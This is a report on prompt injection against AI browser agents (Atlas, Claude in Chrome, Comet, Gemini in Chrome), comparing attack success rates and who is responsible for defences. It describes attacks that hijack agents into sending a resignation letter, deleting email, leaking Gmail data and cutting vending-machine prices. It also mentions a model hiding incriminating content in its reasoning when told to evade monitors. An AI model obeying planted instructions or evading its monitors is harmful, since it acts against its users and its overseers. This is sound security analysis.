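# AI browser agents built and sold by one company: who answers for attacks hidden in web pages

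## What a browser agent is and who controls each part of it

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser on a user's behalf. A user might ask one to compare flights, fill in a supplier's order form or work through a morning's email. The agent uses the same sites the user would, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Perplexity, best known for AI search, announced Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. OpenAI followed in October with its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled Atlas to close in August 2026 while moving the agent into its ChatGPT desktop app. Anthropic sells an agent, Claude in Chrome, as an extension for Google's browser, and Google builds an agent based on its own Gemini models into Chrome.

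Strangers write most of the open web and much of what arrives in an inbox. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent will read so that it serves them instead of the user. If several companies supplied the agent's parts, they can argue about who was at fault for a successful attack. A vertically integrated agent, whose model and product come from the same company, leaves less to argue about because that company has no outside supplier to blame. The company also has to vouch for the agent's behaviour on pages it has never seen and cannot edit, and it is much less clear that any company can do that.

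### One email task, step by step

Take a user who is about to go on holiday and asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply.

The agent's software first needs a description of the mail page that a model can work with. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial agent, describes two main ways to get one. The software can take a screenshot and leave the model to work out where the buttons are. Or it can use the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. The outline is far shorter than the page's code. In one example, a form field takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the outline, each with a reference number. Vardanyan's own agent uses both the outline and screenshots, because each leaves out things that the other shows.

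The software then adds this description to the model's context, which is everything the model works from when it produces its next output. The context already holds the company's standing instructions, the user's request and some record of the steps so far. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured line that amounts to "type these words into field 39". The model cannot click or type, so ordinary software around it receives the line, finds field 39 on the live page and enters the words. The software then adds a new description of the page to the context, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

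The agent's clicks reach the mail site in the user's own session, so the site treats them as the user's. Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's August 2026 release announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions the extension may request, which include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites. Chrome's permission is that broad, and the narrower limits, such as a prompt before the agent uses a new site, come from OpenAI's software. OpenAI, rather than the browser's maker, therefore decides how much of this access the agent uses in practice.

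### Where a planted instruction gets in

In December 2025 OpenAI published a demonstration of exactly this task going wrong, in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company's automated attack-finding system had placed a malicious email in the user's inbox, with instructions to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The user later asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email in the course of the work, its text entered the context, and the agent sent the resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. The attack needed no stolen password and no bug in the browser, and the user did not have to open the email. (OpenAI used the exploit to strengthen Atlas's defences.)

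The attack works because the company's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox all reach the language model as one long sequence of text. Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's words end and a page's words begin, and they train the model to give the user's words more weight. But the markers are also part of the sequence, and the extra weight is a tendency produced by training that no separate program enforces.

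Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago, when attackers typed commands into web forms and databases ran them. They fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents through separate channels, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Today's language models have no equivalent separation. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because it has to follow many of them to do its job, such as entering a date in a certain format or ticking a box to continue.

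Products differ in how carefully they separate the user's instructions from the text of a web page. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, another browser company, reported that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, called the finding unsurprising. Attackers can also hide instructions where a person won't see them but software that extracts the page's text may pick them up. Vardanyan describes attacks that used white text on a white background, or comments in the page's code.

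A browser agent also gets around one of a browser's main protections against hostile sites. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the mail in the next. The agent can read and act in both tabs because the user can. The malicious page can therefore get at the mail if the model follows an instruction on the page. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four prompt injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail.

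Companies place safeguards at several points in the loop. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of known attacks. It also runs detectors, called probes, over the content of pages and emails as they reach the model. When a probe flags a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. A separate classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks a mismatch. In the holiday example, the classifier would have to detect that a letter to the chief executive is not an out-of-office reply. OpenAI designs its agents to ask the user for confirmation before consequential steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase.

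Trained detectors and classifiers sometimes make mistakes, as the model does. Vardanyan argues that such safeguards make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack, and that even a 1% rate of vulnerability is too high for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. Vardanyan has a commercial interest in this argument as the founder of FillApp, whose agent takes the more restricted approach the paper recommends, with limits written in code. The technical point still holds, and OpenAI makes a similar one when it acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

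Asking users to approve each website does little against the resignation email. OpenAI's agents ask before using a new site unless the user has chosen a looser setting, but here the site is the user's own mail, which the user has every reason to approve, and the hostile text is in one of the messages. According to Notebookcheck, approving a site in the browser that OpenAI runs on its own servers does not approve every action there, and the user still has to confirm each booking or payment. This second confirmation could catch a resignation letter if the user reads the request before agreeing to it.

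### Four roles and the gaps between them

An agent usually involves several parties. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model. The deployer turns the model into a product and offers it to users. Tool vendors supply functions that the agent can call, such as a connection to a calendar. The user sets the task, lets the agent use a set of logins and answers its requests for approval. One party can hold more than one role, and a website can be a tool vendor as well as a source of text. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes functions that websites can offer to the agent, such as updating a shopping cart, and lists prompt injection among the risks.

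Many deployers did not train the model they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, including five browser agents. Nearly all 30 agents relied on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families.

Suppose a small firm licenses one of these models and builds an email assistant on it. The model provider has tested the model against prompt injection and expects the firm to add whatever checks email requires. The firm has seen a low attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted) and assumes it applies to the finished product. The calendar tool passes on whatever text an invitation contains, and its vendor leaves the screening to whoever calls the tool. The user clicks "always allow", assuming that a product on general sale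 must be safe enough. None of them is especially careless, yet nobody checks the invitation. This is a responsibility gap, a risk nobody has taken on because each party assumes another has dealt with it.

Anthropic publishes separate attack success rates for its models alone and for the same models protected by its probes and classifiers. A firm that licenses only the model but relies on the better rates, measured with those safeguards, has misjudged its own product. Outsiders would struggle to spot the error because so little safety information is public. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items they looked for across the 30 agents. Only four agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

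When the model provider and the deployer are the same company, this misunderstanding is between teams that work together. The team that finds an attack on the product can pass it to the team that trains the model, as OpenAI did with attacks on Atlas. Common ownership doesn't help in the same way at the boundary between company and user. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises users to treat website content as untrusted, to check a site before approving it and to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong page. This advice is sensible for someone watching the screen, but it helps less when an attack is hidden in white text on a white background, or with OpenAI's cloud browser, which can continue a task in the background while the user does something else.

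In this report, "deployer" means the company that makes the product and offers it to users, except where EU law is discussed. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. An accountancy firm whose staff run Claude in Chrome on client files would be a deployer under the Act, but somebody sorting family email at home would not. The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name a "provider". A company that sells an agent built on its own model is therefore the provider of both the model and the system. Perplexity is the provider of Comet as a system even where another company provides the model.

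### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in some hazardous industries routinely use safety cases to make sure that somebody has taken on each risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a claim, explains why the claim follows from facts about the system, and gives evidence for those facts. Britain has required the operators of offshore oil platforms to produce safety cases since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people.

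For the email task, the claim might be that, in fewer than one task in a million, a stranger's message will cause the agent to send something the user did not ask for. The argument could be that a hostile message has to get past the model's training, then the screening of incoming text, then the check on outgoing actions. The evidence would be test results for each of these three defenses.

An invented example shows how such an argument can go wrong. If 4% of attacks succeed against the model alone, the screening misses 20% of them and the action check misses 10%, multiplying the three gives 0.08%, or one attack in 1,250. But that is valid only if the failures are independent. If the wordings that work against the model also get past both checks, the true figure could be as high as 4%. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds, will look for those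 wordings. So the argument has to be backed by tests in which people try hard to break the whole system. A company that owns every part can run these tests with full access to the model's workings and retrain the model on what it finds. A deployer that licenses its model can also attack its own product, but it usually has to wait for the model provider to fix the model.

Knowing how often an attack succeeds is not enough to work out the risk per task. That risk also depends on how often the agent meets an attack, which varies with what is on the web and what attackers currently find worth doing. OpenAI describes the places where its agent may encounter hostile instructions as an "effectively unbounded surface area" that includes attachments, calendar invites, forums and arbitrary webpages. A safety claim that covers all of these is also unbounded, because nobody can list the conditions it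 covers, sample them fairly or limit them.

### Who controls which layer

An argument of this kind needs evidence from each layer it relies on, and the companies control different layers. The table shows which layers each company controlled in December 2026.

| Layer | OpenAI (ChatGPT desktop app, Chrome extension) | Anthropic (Claude in Chrome) | Perplexity (Comet) | Google (Gemini in Chrome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
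| Model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Largely other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic; the model behind browser control is unconfirmed | Google |
| Agent software and safeguards | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity, with a page-screening model adapted from Alibaba's Qwen | Google |
| Browser | OpenAI for its built-in and cloud browsers; Google for the extension | Google | Perplexity, on the open-source Chromium code | Google |
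| Extension store | Google, for the Chrome extension | Google | Google, for the Chrome extensions that users add | Google, though its agent needs no extension |
| Web content | Third parties | Third parties | Third parties | Third parties, including on sites that Google runs |
| User's accounts | The user and each account's host; OpenAI's servers hold cloud browser sessions | The user and each account's host | The user and each account's host | The user and each account's host, often Google itself |

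Perplexity's model is the hardest to identify. Staufer and colleagues' *AI Agent Index* lists the model behind Comet as "unsure". Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's announcements, records that Perplexity added Computer, its general-purpose agent, to Comet's assistant in July 2026. Computer runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others, and users can choose among them. Cubbins's *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (2026) reports that by September, Perplexity was charging for Comet's browser control in Computer credits. This suggests, but does not prove, that the same outside models now control the browser in Comet.

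The companies are therefore integrated to different degrees. Google owns the model, the agent, the browser and the store. OpenAI is almost as integrated when a customer uses its built-in browser, but less so when the customer installs the Chrome extension to reach accounts already open in Chrome. Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, which is the kind of integration that matters most for prompt injection, but the agent runs in a competitor's browser and reaches customers through that competitor's store. At general release, the agent ran only in that browser. Perplexity has its own browser, Comet, but mostly uses models that belong to others. Comet is also only partly Perplexity's own work, because it uses Chromium, according to Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Looks Beyond Search With Its AI Browser, Comet*, and Google leads the Chromium project. Perplexity's page-screening safeguard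 began as an open Qwen model, according to AiNews' *How BrowseSafe detects prompt injection threats in AI browser agents*.

Customers also have some control. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator can restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains, so a safety case would have to cover less of the web. An approved domain may still contain text that nobody has vetted, since it could be a mail service or a forum. Google runs Gmail and can filter a message before its agent opens it, which Anthropic cannot do with the same inbox, but Google does not control who sends the messages.

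## OpenAI's Atlas: testing from the inside against an attack surface without limits

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 and at first told users little about prompt injection. The launch post mostly left the subject to a system card, OpenAI's report on the safety testing of a new model or feature, which dated from July and covered an earlier agent. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called this the biggest disappointment of the launch. By 22 October, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, had responded to questions about prompt injection in a long post on Twitter.

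Stuckey wrote that OpenAI had attacked its own agent extensively before release, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards. But Stuckey still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources on it. The long-term goal was an agent that users could trust with their browser as they would their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend".

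Willison objected to the comparison. People lend a friend a logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system would not. If the agent misuses a login, the only parties left to hold responsible are OpenAI, the user, and an attacker who may never be identified.

Stuckey also left some precautions to users. The post recommended a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials, for any task that doesn't need an account. For logged-in tasks, it recommended narrow requests on very trusted sites. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent whenever the user moved away from the tab. Willison immediately tested this on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online bank. Atlas kept navigating both sites after Willison switched to another application.

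That was one person's quick check on two sites, and it doesn't show whether Atlas failed to recognise the sites as sensitive or failed to notice that the user had left. Either way, the fault was in the browser's software, not the model. OpenAI made both, so it didn't have to wait for another company to fix the fault.

Willison did see one advantage in OpenAI running the whole service. The company can watch all its users for signs of a new attack and block it quickly, although too late for the first people it hits. He was less impressed by the safeguards and, like Vardanyan, did not think that stopping 99% of attacks was enough.

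### How the automated attacker works

On 22 December OpenAI described its own search for the remaining attacks. It had built an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections that work against the browser agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

In the resignation letter case, the attacker controlled an email in the user's inbox and aimed to make the agent send the letter. The attacker first drafts an email, which it can test in a simulator that runs the agent through the task as though the email were really there. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's actions and its reasoning, the working text that a model produces before it acts. If the agent ignored the email, the record may show why. The attacker revises the draft and reruns the simulation several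 times before it commits to a final version.

The record is much more useful to an attacker than a pass or fail result. An attacker who learns only that the letter was not sent has to guess whether the agent never opened the email, opened it and treated it as suspicious, or started writing the letter and then stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI gives several reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. The method suits tasks such as sending a resignation letter, which take many steps and reward the attacker only at the last one. It also resembles how a persistent human attacker works, and it improves with more computing power or a better starting model. According to the company, most earlier automated testing had only got agents to produce a particular piece of text or make a single unintended tool call. The new attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps.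 It also found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent's model against the attacks that still succeed, so that the model learns to ignore them and continue the user's task. By the time of the post, OpenAI had already released one of these new versions, called checkpoints, to every Atlas user. Its engineers also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique against its users, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

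### Which steps depend on owning what

Some of this work is open to any well-funded security team. The table sets out what each step requires.

| Step | Ownership needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train an attacker model | Neither | It takes a capable model and computing power, but not the target's model |
| Simulate the agent faithfully | Product | The copy needs the real agent's software, standing instructions and safeguards |
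| Return the agent's full reasoning | Both | The model provider controls access to the reasoning, and the product determines what the model is reasoning about |
| Revise the attack | Neither | The attacker needs only the record |
| Train a new checkpoint | Model | Only someone with access to the model's internal parameters can retrain it |
| Change monitoring, instructions and other safeguards | Product | These belong to the software around the model |
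| Send the new checkpoint to every user | Both | One party has to supply it and the other has to adopt it |
| Turn attacks seen in use into training material | Both | The product shows the attacks and the model has to learn from them |

Consider how a company with a licensed model would have handled the resignation letter. It could have trained an attacker, run it against its own email assistant and watched the letter go out. It might have added a rule that no message to a new recipient leaves without approval. But OpenAI does not disclose the full reasoning to outside users, so the company would have known less about why the agent obeyed. It would then have had to report the problem to the model provider and hope that a fix for one customer's email assistant ranked high enough to enter the next round of training. (A company that builds on an open model can retrain it, but then it has become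 something of a model provider itself.)

OpenAI had no such wait, and this is the best evidence in the Atlas case that common ownership helps.

The advantage of seeing the agent's reasoning may shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the model OpenAI released that September, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI is concerned there about monitoring a model that misbehaves, and it found the problem largely in tests where the model was told to evade its monitors. But if written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what a model is about to do, an automated attacker will presumably also learn less from it about why an attack failed.

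### What the December post claims

OpenAI hopes three strengths will keep it ahead of outside attackers: "white-box" access to its models (it can see their inner workings), a deep understanding of its own defences, and large-scale computing power. In the same post, it calls the attack surface "effectively unbounded" and says prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

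These statements are compatible because the three strengths determine how hard OpenAI can search for attacks, while the admissions concern how much there is to search. A search that finds no attack proves very little when nobody can say what share of the possible attacks it covered, and more computing power doesn't reveal that share. OpenAI accordingly claims to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly" and to reduce the risk over time, but doesn't claim that Atlas is safe on any given page.

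Even the reduction is hard to judge, because OpenAI gives no attack success rate for Atlas before or after the December update. OpenAI says the new checkpoint resists attacks that the old one did not, but readers cannot tell whether half as many attacks now succeed or a hundredth as many, or how often the attacker beats the new checkpoint.

The post ends with precautions for users, which can be tested against the company's own example. One is to use logged-out mode where possible, which doesn't help someone who wants an out-of-office reply set up in their own mail account. Another is to give the agent specific instructions instead of asking it to review the inbox and do whatever is needed, but the user in the demonstration had asked for one specific thing. The remaining advice is to check confirmation requests carefully. The agent should have asked before sending the letter, but OpenAI doesn't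 explain whether a request appeared.

Confirmation has a further weakness as a last line of defence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes giving the model a written policy on when to ask for approval and training it to follow that policy. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, scored 0.99 out of 1 on confirming high-stakes communications and 0.98 on financial transactions. These scores are good, but OpenAI lists them separately from its prompt injection tests. If the model decides when to ask, an email that gets it to resign on the user's behalf may also get it to treat the resignation as already approved. A check in ordinary software would not depend on the model in this way.

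### Atlas closes and its browsing moves

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported on 10 July that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. Users were left with the cloud browser, the Chrome extension and the desktop app's built-in browser, which can log into accounts and download files. OpenAI presented the change as building on what it had learned from Atlas users.

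The move affected OpenAI's control differently in each browser. In the built-in browser, OpenAI has the same control it had in Atlas. In the cloud browser, it also controls the machine, so it is well placed to record what the agent loads and to stop a session from its end. But safeguards such as watch mode make little sense there because they rely on somebody looking at the tab. In Chrome, OpenAI can only build safeguards that Google's browser allows an extension to have.

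A safety case for Atlas would have covered one browser, but one for its replacement needs an argument for each of three settings, and evidence from one setting does not automatically apply to the others. If OpenAI found in testing that freezing a tab stopped a certain attack, it could make that change to its own browser immediately, but it would have to find out whether an extension can do the same in Chrome.

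It is also hard to keep track of the model. On 6 August, OpenAI's second system card for the same family, *GPT-5.6* (2026), announced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI kept the July versions in its coding tool, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work, the agent service it had introduced alongside the closure of Atlas. For a time, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once, and the prompt injection score in the August card was for the one that ChatGPT Work did not use.

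A model's score can also change while its name stays the same. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting known attacks in the April 2026 system card, down from 0.998 for its predecessor. In the July card, OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at a perfect 1.000 for attacks of this kind and notes generally that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models. A company that owns both the model and the product can change the model at any time. This makes fast repairs possible, but it also means that a test result may describe a model that users no longer have.

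### GPT-Red and the published rates

OpenAI published no attack success rates for Atlas, but it has published many for its models. Until the summer of 2026, these came from tests using collections of known attacks. In the original GPT-5.6 card, Sol resisted every attack in a test of connectors, the links between ChatGPT and services such as email. It scored 0.910 on a harder set aimed at search and tool calls, where GPT-5.1 had scored 0.423.

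A perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones, and OpenAI soon had a much stronger tester. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes an attacker model that the company trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest efforts to refine a finished model. GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward for each attack that worked, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and still completing the original task, since a model could otherwise resist attacks by refusing to do anything. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what would count as a successful attack.

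OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The humans found a working attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, so anyone who judged GPT-5.1 by the human results would have missed most of the scenarios in which it could fail.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave it a description of the system but incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and software. GPT-Red could practise on a simulated copy, where it saw the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its aims against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The result supports the simulation method, since attacks developed on a copy worked on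 the original. It also suggests that being an insider is less of an advantage, because GPT-Red succeeded without most of an insider's knowledge and access. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red from the public, but another group with enough computing power could train something similar.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reported that Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or of the company that built the product. Attacks hidden in emails, pages or files, which OpenAI calls indirect, are the kind of prompt injection that matters for a browser agent, and the 0.05% figure does not cover them. OpenAI published figures for indirect attacks on 3 August in an update to the GPT-5.6 card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), their average success rate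 was 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest of the three. Sol's rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times its rate for direct ones.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did much better. The next table compares it with Sol on four tests from OpenAI's published results. Lower numbers are better on all four.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
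| Direct attacks, OpenAI's own test | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect attacks, OpenAI's own test | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect attacks collected by Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Planted instructions on a message board during a browsing task | 52% | 0% |

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark for OpenAI contained 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The figures of 27.0% and 8.5% estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who can send a second email after the first one fails. Gray Swan's work is partly tied to the companies whose models it tests. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and American and British government institutes co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on one of its large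 public competitions.

On OpenAI's own indirect test, Astra failed about 18 times less often than Sol, but on Gray Swan's attacks the improvement was only about threefold. The two tests count failures differently, but converting Gray Swan's estimates to a rate per attempt, with the rough assumption that attempts are independent, still gives less than a fourfold improvement. A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red method and also uses GPT-Red for its internal test, and a model can be expected to improve most against the kind of attacker it trained with. People planting text on the open web will not all attack the way GPT-Red does, so Gray Swan's smaller figure is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist them.

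An agent's resistance to attacks also depends on which model it runs on. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra. A score of 97.13% means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, nearly 14 times Astra's rate. A new release also need not be an improvement. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The card's opening highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, do not include prompt injection. They do include a decline in the new models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts by which users try to get forbidden help from a model). In response, OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse.

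### Whether any of this measures the browser

None of these rates comes from an attack on Atlas, the built-in browser, the cloud browser or the Chrome extension as a customer would use it. OpenAI's internal tests put a model in constructed scenarios, some involving web pages. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, in scenarios that included computer use, but OpenAI reports one combined figure and does not identify any of its browser products as the target. The live agents in the GPT-Red work were a vending machine and a coding tool. As TechRepublic points out, the GPT-5.6 percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

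Two tests in the Astra card come closer. In the first, the models carried out tasks in realistic email, web browsing and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that made mistakes easy. Under the default confirmation policy, Astra produced an unintended result, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this test measures an agent's own errors, not its resistance to a stranger trying to cause them. The policy also did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

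The second is the message board in the last row of the table. OpenAI gave the models a browsing task with no internet connection, only a simulated board on which it had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and followed none of the instructions. Sol engaged in 84% and followed the instructions 52% of the time. OpenAI classes this as a test of communication between agents, but in practice the agent comes across planted text while browsing. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out the bad behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of what happens on ordinary websites. Still, it is almost 14 times the 3.77% of indirect attacks that Sol gave way to in OpenAI's main test, because the testers chose different pages for the model to read.

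The work OpenAI described in December 2025 did target the browser agent, but OpenAI has published no rate for it.

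## Anthropic's Claude in Chrome: what the published attack rates measure

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since announcing it on 26 August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports that the company attacked the agent with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards built for the browser and 11.2% of the time with them.

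One successful attack used an email that appeared to come from the user's employer. The sender asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. Claude read the message while processing the inbox and deleted the user's emails. With the new safeguards, Claude recognised the same message as phishing and did not act on it.

Anthropic also tested a smaller set of four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions placed in an invisible form field or in a tab's title. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. The announcement therefore gave two rates for the same safeguards, 11.2% and 0%, because each was measured on a different set of attacks.

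All the tests ran in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which the agent requests approval far less often. By default, the pilot version needed the user's approval to publish anything, make a purchase or share personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. Most pilot users were probably better protected than the 11.2% rate suggests, provided they read what they were approving.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the 11.2% attack success rate in autonomous mode "still a catastrophic failure rate". He thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen, but could hardly imagine that releasing such an agent was a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also didn't think it was reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks. That objection applies to the default setting, where the agent asks first and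 the user has to spot the attack.

### The November figures

Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan on 24 November 2025, and to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans in December. With the November expansion, it published results from a new test in which an automated attacker tried and combined techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered, since never opening a hostile page doesn't show that an agent can resist the attack on it.

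Claude Opus 4.5, then the newest model, failed against 8.0% of these attacks on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The safeguards lowered the rate more than the newer model did. Sonnet 4.5, one of three other models Anthropic tested, failed against 13.8% on its own. Moving to Opus 4.5 cut that rate by less than half, while adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 cut it to 1.9%.

The safeguards from the original pilot did much worse. In August they had roughly halved the attack success rate, but on the November test they reduced Sonnet 4's rate by less than a quarter, from 13.8% to 10.7%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't name the model behind the August figures, but it was an early sign that how well a safeguard works depends on which attacks it is used against.

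Anthropic qualified the new figure, writing that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

### Three defences and what each one requires

By general release on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began, Anthropic was relying on three main defences. Owning both the model and the product helps with all three, but more with some than others.

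The first is training, in which Anthropic plants attacks in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. The company also keeps a library of attacks drawn from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It adds any attack that works against a current model to the library and uses it to help train the next models and the safeguards. As at OpenAI, only the company that owns the model can do this retraining.

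The probes are the second defence, and they depend even more on owning the model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic describes them as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A probe can therefore use information about how Claude is processing a page as well as the words on it. An outside company can screen a page with a separate classifier, but it can't build this kind of probe without access to the model's internal representations. A probe only warns Claude, so this defence still relies partly on the model.

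Any deployer could build something like the third defence, the action classifier, because it needs only the user's request and the proposed action. Anthropic had already developed the mechanism for Claude Code, its programming agent, where the combination of probes and action classifier is called auto mode.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues that the probes and the classifier fail independently because the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That difference alone doesn't establish independence. Suppose the user asks Claude to forward an invoice to a supplier, and a planted instruction changes only the supplier's address. Both layers might miss an attack this subtle because the instruction and the resulting action both look like part of the task. The card gives browser attack rates with both layers off and with both on. To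 check whether the failures are independent, readers would also need the rate for each layer alone against the same attacks.

Owning both the model and the safeguards also affects which models a company is willing to release. On Anthropic's newer browser test, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, compared with 0.5% when safeguards were added. A company that sells the whole product can reasonably accept a model that is weak against attacks if the safeguards are strong. But a firm that licensed Opus 4.8 alone and relied on the 0.5% rate would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of about 60.

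### The professional attackers

The 31.5% came from a test that Anthropic introduced because the old one had become too easy. By May 2026 the old test's automated attacker almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8. For the new test, Anthropic hired professional testers to find new attacks in more complicated web environments, and selected 129 environments that it had kept out of the tested models' training. Each attack had ten attempts. A program inside the environment checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

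Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 62.8% of the environments, twice the rate per attempt. The safeguards cut that share to 3.9%, or five environments.

Two months later, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. The July card also reports a lower rate for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) compared with 0.5% in the May card. Its rate without safeguards was still 31.5%. Since the model had not changed, the improvement presumably came from the safeguards, although a difference of about five successes could be partly luck.

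The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero rate but explained that the result held only with auto mode on. This matters because rates measured with auto mode on hide large differences between models. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 failed 0.93% of the time and Mythos 5, a far more capable model, failed 29.7% of the time, about five times the 5.9% rate of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in May. With auto mode, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both scored zero, so a customer who saw only those results would not know that Mythos 5 depended much more on safeguards outside the model.

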